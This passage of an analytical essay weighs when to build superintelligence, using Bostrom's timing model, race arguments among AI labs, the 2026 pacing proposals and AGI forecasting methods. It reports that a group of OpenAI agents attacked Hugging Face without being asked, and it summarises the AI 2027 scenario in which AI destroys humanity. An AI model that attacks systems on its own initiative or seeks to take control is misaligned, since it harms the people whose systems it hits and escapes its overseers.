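Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies a simple rule. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

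(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the rule is to launch once the risk falls to 19%. After that, another year of safety work would save fewer people than would die during the delay.

The death rate in this model is too high for judging short delays. Bostrom set it at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people, because most people are young enough to survive a wait of a few years. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same rule would mean launching once the risk falls to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Short delays come out best in the basic model partly because of this simplification.

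Bostrom then made the model more realistic. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, while a better quality of life after launch shortens it. He also let the pace of safety work vary, since researchers can learn much more once they have the system to study. He therefore often favoured a strategy he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

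He listed many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Faster chips might also accumulate during a pause and make progress more abrupt after the pause ended. He said that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

#### Objections to the surgery comparison

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, found Bostrom's position abhorrent and thought Bostrom's disclaimers let him avoid responsibility for what his calculations encourage. He objected that the calculations measure people's wellbeing and largely ignore their preferences. He expected that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%.

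Critics made related points when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation ignores things living people want, such as the survival of their children. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said he was working out what follows from one part of a plausible moral view, not defending his framework as the correct one.

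Another commenter asked why Bostrom hadn't given more attention to medical research as another way to save the same lives. Bostrom accepted that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, but noted that it had been slow so far. This is an important weakness in the 97% figure. If narrower AI systems could slow ageing, people would have a safer way to live longer, and much of the benefit would no longer count in favour of building superintelligence.

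### Counting future generations

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. He pointed out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay would mean losing a huge number of them. Yet he concluded that utilitarians should try to make this future as likely as possible, rather than bring it about as soon as possible.

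Suppose a good future would last a billion years, each worth the same. A ten-year delay would reduce its value by one part in 100 million, but reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years. On this view, almost any delay that makes AI safer is worthwhile.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones did so for a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI left the death rate unchanged, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI halved it, because every later generation would live longer too. But this assumes that the alternative is never to have AI. If equally good AI could arrive later at a lower risk, nearly all those generations would get the longer lives anyway.

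On LessWrong, critics and defenders of Bostrom's paper disagreed about how much living people care about future ones. Some pointed to falling birth rates, and to voters who prefer cheap fuel now to a stable climate later. Others replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The second reply seems right, because someone can refuse to make large sacrifices for distant descendants and still think it would be terrible if there were none.

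Policymakers may not have to settle how much weight to give future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argued that counting future generations fully would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive, and that democratic governments can't adopt such a policy. They thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's estimate, which supports spending 1% of output, is an example.

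### Consent and unequal shares

In all of these calculations, a planner or an average person decides for everyone. Patients normally choose whether to have an operation, but most people at risk from superintelligence would have no say in its launch. Haggstrom thought requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he called for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Someone dying of cancer could reply that they never consented to a delay either. This is a serious point, but a delay leaves people with the dangers they already face, while a launch adds a new one that nobody can escape. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles. If Binder is right, whoever decides may be tempted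 to take more risk than is good for everyone else.

People also differ in how much they have to gain, which averages don't show. With a curvature of 2 and a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption, the break-even risk is 55% for someone who now consumes a quarter of the American average, but 3% for someone who consumes four times the average. Bostrom similarly concluded that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore justify more risk, provided they receive the benefits.

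The break-even risk is lower when the gains are shared unequally. If half of the population becomes 19 times as rich and the other half gains nothing, average consumption still rises tenfold. But at a curvature of 2, the break-even risk falls from 13% to 7% for the population as a whole, and to zero for the half that gains nothing.

### Waiting to learn, and outcomes that cannot be reversed

A project can pass the break-even test and still be worth postponing. Suppose the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 21%. The average is 11%, which is below the 13% break-even risk for a tenfold gain at a curvature of 2. Building now is worth 0.89 × 6.9 = 6.14, compared with 6 for never building. But if waiting revealed the true risk, people could build if it was 1% and refuse if it was 21%, for an average value of (0.99 × 6.9 + 6) / 2 = 6.42. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces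 that value by more than 0.28, or about 4%.

Waiting is valuable here because people can end a delay but can't undo an extinction. Jones cites a similar result by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), who find that the best time to adopt a transformative technology can be later if its harms are partly irreversible. Delay also does irreversible harm, though, because people die during it.

The example assumes that waiting reveals the true risk. Bostrom also modelled safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very risky system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improved the expected outcome in his model, because developers could launch early after good results and wait after bad ones.

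The value of delay also depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a rule that limits the chance of catastrophe to about 1% a month and the delay to a year. In this scenario, safety research has to halve the danger from the final system almost six times to meet the risk limit, which would take about 17 months if a company devoted all its computing power to it. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so the rule allows at most 30 months in total. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings would take about 34 months, and no policy could meet both limits.

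Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then following the original development path. This is possible because the company's computing power keeps growing. If it quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. In the model, one version of this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 75% comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the figures are an illustration of the trade-off, not a forecast. Gan doesn't convert the lost services and the risk into a common unit, so the model can't show whether the remaining 8% risk is worth taking.

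All of these break-even calculations also treat death as the worst outcome. Several of Bostrom's critics worried about a future in which a few people use their control of superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. At a curvature of 2, adding a 2% chance of a future as bad as life today is good (−6 rather than +6) lowers the acceptable risk of extinction for a tenfold gain from 13% to about 9%.

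Jones also pointed out that his model omits any extra harm from extinction. Its planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, since it also ends families, cultures and everything that people hoped to leave behind. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

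### Whether developers have done the calculation

None of the works discussed here contains a comparable calculation by a developer. These works include Google DeepMind's safety paper, Amodei's essays and OpenAI's published principles. Bostrom and Gan both review earlier models but mention none by a developer. A company may have made such a calculation privately.

Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, and he thinks AI could extend human life to 150 years. A 40-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 would then have 110 years left instead of 40, which gives a break-even risk of 64%. Amodei's 25% is below that, so on this calculation the gamble is worth taking even if every bad outcome means extinction. If AI brought only a tenfold rise in consumption, the gamble would not be worth taking at a utility curvature of 2, where the break-even risk is 13%.

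Whether to build AI now also depends on whether the alternative is waiting or never building it. If ten more years of safety work would reduce the risk from 25% to 15%, a 40-year-old in a rich country would do better to wait, because they have only a few percent chance of dying before 50. Building AI now would still be much better than never building it.

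## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A developer can postpone its own system but not everyone else's. If its rivals carry on, the world still gets advanced AI, and the developer that waited has less say in how it turns out. People who fear AI have founded AI companies for this reason. Their argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. The first builders will shape the result.
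3. We are more careful than our rivals.
4. Therefore our taking part makes a catastrophe less likely.

The baseline is AI built by others, so the argument can succeed even if AI is a net harm.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

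*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise fits this reasoning, because a developer that joins a race only to make the outcome safer should be willing to lose to a safer competitor.

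Amodei and other OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company could also change how others build it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

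The claim that AI is coming regardless is partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI was founded in response to Google, and Anthropic became one more company that the next founder could call unstoppable. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, its date is not fixed, and a company that brings it forward by two years leaves everyone two years less to prepare.

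### How a more careful company can raise the risk

Suppose a lone developer would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10%. A more careful company then enters the field. Its own system would carry a risk of only 6%, and it finishes first half the time. But the competition makes the original developer cut corners, which raises that developer's risk to 15%. The total risk is now

0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 15% = 10.5%

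The newcomer really is more careful than its rival, both before and after the race begins, and the world is still slightly worse off.

Let *r* be the rival's risk when it works alone, *r*′ its risk in a race, *s* the newcomer's risk, and *w* the chance that the newcomer finishes first. Joining lowers the total only if

*r*′ − *r* < (*r* − *s*) × *w* / (1 − *w*)

In the example, joining does harm if the rival's risk rises by more than four percentage points, and it rises by five. If the newcomer led three-quarters of the time, the limit would be twelve points. This is a reason to want to lead, but a company that tries to lead more often has to work faster, which may increase both its own risk and its rival's. If the newcomer instead set an example that cut the rival's risk to 8%, the total risk would fall to 7%.

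The argument therefore depends on how much a company's presence changes the risk from everyone else's systems. Nobody has measured this effect, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google, but its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Google's managers to declare a "code red" and announce their own chatbot within three months. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

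His account of recruitment is evidence for the other side, as is Altman's promise, made within a day of Anthropic's, to give outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI. But the recruitment account comes from someone defending his own company, and even if it is true, a rival could copy Anthropic's safety practices and still move faster than it would have without competition from Anthropic.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its own standards are still far too low. He also noted that Amodei had conceded that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If a company in second place keeps most of its influence on other companies' safety practices and does less to speed up the field, the argument for joining the race doesn't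 justify trying to lead it.

### When the rival is China

Governments and developers make the same argument about countries. In a paper that sets out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape its rules and norms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

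This version of the argument depends on more than who is more careful. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction might accept a higher risk of an accident to prevent such a dictatorship.

The size of America's lead also matters. In January 2026, Amodei thought China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A country that is three years ahead can spend a year on safety and still be ahead, so a large lead is a reason to slow down. If the lead is small, slowing down is riskier, but racing also leaves less time to make the systems safe.

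Other critics question the idea of a race itself. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how industry has used this idea since the mid-2010s to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the assumption that whoever reaches AGI first wins. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States did, and neither country won permanently. AI might be different if the leader's systems build better ones, so that a small lead grows by itself.

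### Why each developer waits for the others

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

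In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The developers say something different, that they would slow down if the others did. Economists call this an assurance game. Here are invented payoffs for one developer:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This developer races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Reliable inspections could therefore be enough, because each side only needs to know what the other is doing. If racing against a slow rival were worth 5 instead of 3, slowing down would never be better, and only penalties or rewards would change the result.

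The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that applies similar reasoning to two unequal competitors. Its four parameters are the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up. In the last case, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the trailing side from sprinting, but taking away its chips does not. The newspaper concluded that Amodei relied too much on chip controls and too little on sharing evidence of danger with China. Chip controls could still make the sprint less likely to succeed, even if they don't make China want to stop.

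### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short open letter. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

The open letter's signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that the world would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to buy time, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stressed this difference and endorsed the request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories argued that no company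 or country could slow development alone.

The letter assumes that verification is an unsolved problem, stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the speed of the whole field (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The request is easy to support because people can want a way to slow AI development without agreeing on when to use it. It also leaves open what developers should do if AI becomes dangerous before the tools exist.

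### We Must Pace the Frontier

On 12 September, Amodei went further. He wanted developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

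He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading developer would give outside experts the same kind of access as employees. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
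- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Competition law makes some agreements of this kind difficult, so they would need government support. Amodei preferred regulation that covers every leading American developer, with voluntary standards in the meantime.
- **Global coordination.** Democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, while restricting China's access to advanced chips. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

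The employees wanted someone to invent the tools, but Amodei thought evaluators inside companies could already do much of the checking. Evaluators who can see a training run and talk to the engineers should notice more than an inspector who reads a report. Amodei's precedent was bank supervision, but Karpf pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because governments can punish the banks. This objection is strongest in a true prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would break the agreement even if everyone could see the violation.

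Checking another country is much harder. Amodei took the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering users' questions. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. An AI treaty might similarly have to limit something visible, such as chips, rather than the rate of progress. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability.

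In November, Amodei proposed an American law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model until at least January.

### The case against a slowdown

The Trump administration thinks that companies should regulate themselves and stay ahead of China. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* quotes the president's usual summary, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. If they are right, even a small chance that China would break an agreement is a strong reason to refuse one. Amodei didn't persuade Beijing either. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted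 in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Musk said Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Delaying a release protects people from misuse, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released the model involved.

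Another objection is that a joint slowdown would protect the leading companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply with the rules. Amodei's June proposal would apply only to models trained with a large amount of computing power, so it would spare most start-ups but not a serious challenger. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the employees' letter, said in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere. They could still favour rules that help their employers.

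### Whether one developer should stop alone

Some critics think a company that believes its own warnings should stop developing advanced AI even if others continue. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that it stop. Michaël Trazzi, who protested outside Google DeepMind in London, asked the company to promise to stop if the other developers did.

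A developer that was wrong to join a race can also be wrong to leave it, because leaving may not undo the harm. In the earlier example, joining raised the risk from 10% to 10.5%. If the newcomer now leaves and the rival becomes as careful as before, the risk returns to 10%. But if other competitors have arrived and the rival's risk stays at 15%, leaving makes things worse. If these are the only two possibilities, the newcomer should leave only if the rival is more than 90% likely to regain its old caution.

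This calculation leaves out the effect a dramatic exit might have on public opinion. A leading developer that gave up its business would provide much stronger evidence of its fears than one that published an essay, and might persuade a government to stop the others. Some critics also reject the calculation because they think it is wrong to help build something that may kill everyone, even if someone else would take your place, just as a hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job.

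Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. Only the first reason depends on what others would do. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei wouldn't, his decision doesn't depend on the claim that someone else would build AI anyway, and he has to defend building it on its own merits.

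### After the midterm elections

Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. According to Mathis (2026) in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, many of the Democrats had promised to rein in AI companies, and several communities voted to restrict data centres. A bill that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes protections against AI's dangers. It was still not law after the election, and Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, which would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

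Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argued that voters wanted a pause on AI itself and that governments should enforce it through controls on chips. That proposal directly challenges the claim that AI is coming regardless, since very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Limits on data centres are easier to avoid. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, which opposes a national ban on data centres, notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A banker whom NDTV interviewed expected data centres already under construction to keep new models coming through 2028.

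## How forecasts are made, and how earlier ones turned out

A ten-year judgement of AGI depends on when it arrives. If it arrives in year two, eight years of its benefits and most of its dangers fall inside the decade, but if it arrives in year twelve, none do. An arrival late in the decade can make the same technology look bad, because the dangers may come at once while the benefits build up over years. Suppose AGI brings 1 unit of benefit a year, and introducing it carries an expected harm of 3 units. Over ten years, the net benefit is 8 − 3 = +5 if AGI arrives in year two, but 1 − 3 = −2 if it arrives in year nine.

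Forecasters estimate the date by extending trends, writing scenarios, questioning panels and pooling the guesses of volunteers online.

### Extending a measured trend

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. The forecast has four steps:

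1. Skilled people do a set of software tasks while METR times them.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the rate is 50%.
4. Forecasters plot these lengths against the models' release dates and extend the line.

Extending the trend line gives a date by which AI should be able to complete tasks of a certain length, but the date depends heavily on which years the line covers. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. A model that can do five-hour tasks needs five doublings to reach 160 hours, roughly a month of work. That would take 35 months at the old rate and about 15 at the new one.

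The new rate also may not last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, but they can't keep raising its share of the total once that share is large.

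A trend also becomes useless when the test becomes too easy for the models. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, METR averaged only the times of people who succeeded, and stopped everyone after eight hours. Leaving out the slowest people makes a hard task look shorter than it is. The tasks also all involve software, so a forecast about law or medicine must also assume that progress there is similar.

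### Writing a detailed scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over coding and AI research by 2027, then designs increasingly intelligent successors. In one ending, AI destroys humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

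Scenario writers start from current trends and repeatedly ask what companies, governments and AI systems would do next. This can reveal problems that a trend line would not show, such as a government seizing a laboratory. But every added detail makes the scenario less likely. If it contains ten events, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, described this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) and said that specific hypotheses were valuable even when a particular one was unlikely.

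Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Its authors published a correction in January 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises their position that they were never confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

They also have a mathematical model, which they update. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much more computing power and algorithmic progress an automated coder would need. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the technology editor 一色 (2026) gave the December 2025 version's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributed the later dates partly to shortages of electricity,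 data centres and chips.

The forecasts then moved back towards the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to arrive, went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again, after adding methods based on developers' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their work. FutureSearch found the same reversal in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI dates and attributed it to Anthropic's rapid progress. Forecasters should revise their dates in both directions as evidence arrives, but the evidence constrains a date only weakly if three months of news can move it by more than a year.

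### Panels and tournaments

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of the same name, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts answer regular surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Participants give probabilities and explain them in writing, and the institute publishes each group's median answer. The median doesn't show how much the forecasts vary. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

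#### The panel's dates for AGI

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey results from April and May 2026. In the survey, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, compared with 2047 for superforecasters.

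Multiplying the experts' median figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These results are approximate, because the medians can come from different people, but they put the chance of AGI within ten years below 20%. For someone who accepts that figure, a ten-year judgement is mostly about AI that falls short of AGI. Amodei thought in June 2026 that powerful AI was likely within a year or two if trends continued. Part of the gap comes from the panel's strict definition, under which a system that did extraordinary research would not count as AGI if a good professional still did better in one occupation.

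The panel expects AI to be very important. On a scale that ranks technologies from 1 to 10, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would match level 8, which includes electricity, by 2040. They gave another 35% to levels 9 and 10, whose examples are agriculture and the rise of humans. Over nine months, superforecasters had raised their average rating from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts had raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

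#### The panel's estimate of catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two scenarios for 2030, one with slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant, and one with rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Insider.gr, citing Bloomberg, gives the overall medians.

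| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' overall figure for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 is at most a fifth of Hubinger's figure for the death of everyone within the next decade. Even the superforecasters' figure of 0.1% by 2030 implies at least 800,000 expected deaths.

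Superforecasters gave about half the probability that experts did. The gap was wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median forecasts for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the tournament brought the groups together from June to October to see whether they could persuade each other. The two projects used different experts, so comparing them doesn't prove that experts have become less worried.

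A smaller project then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the worried group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20%, and the sceptics' as 0.12%. A difference of more than 150 times is too large to come from rounding or careless wording, so the two groups must have started from very different ideas of how the world works.

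Experts and superforecasters agreed more about less extreme events. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

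### Public forecasting platforms

Anyone can join Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict the answers to precisely worded questions. The site combines their predictions into a community forecast, which changes as people update their predictions. In December 2025, jdinkla, who keeps a list of published AGI predictions, recorded a Metaculus date of October 2027 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,700 forecasters. AI improved quickly over the following months, but by late July 2026 the site's date had moved ten months later, to August 2028.

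The wording of the question may explain some of this. To count as weakly general, a system has to pass a particular kind of Turing test (imitating a person in conversation), do well on a university entrance test and learn an old Atari game, among other things. A developer could build a far more useful system and never enter it for these tests. The site's question about the first general AI system also requires the system to assemble a model car. In July, the forecast date for that question was October 2032.

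80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in four years, Metaculus forecasters' average estimate of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five. It reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had come to expect AGI sooner, but none seemed especially reliable.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. One event can't show this, since something with a 70% chance also fails to happen 30% of the time. The Brier score grades a whole set of forecasts:

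Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose seven of ten possible events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. One who gave each event 90% scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as giving each event 50%. A third, who gave 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the three that didn't, scores 0.01. The first forecaster scores much worse than the third, despite being perfectly calibrated, because giving every event the same chance doesn't distinguish those that will happen from those that won't.

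*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the calibration of AGI forecasts can't be measured before AGI arrives, and it recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Even on ForecastBench, a project that compares forecasts by people and AI systems, only a fraction of the questions have answers so far, mostly those with the shortest deadlines, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Superforecasters lead ForecastBench's rankings, but Good Judgment sells their forecasts and so has a reason to advertise the result.

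The Brier score also barely distinguishes between estimates of a rare disaster. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, someone who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.01 and someone who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though the first person thought a catastrophe was a hundred times as likely.

### How the experts did

The 2022 tournament has produced the best evidence so far. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and four were about AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

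| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, knowledge of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
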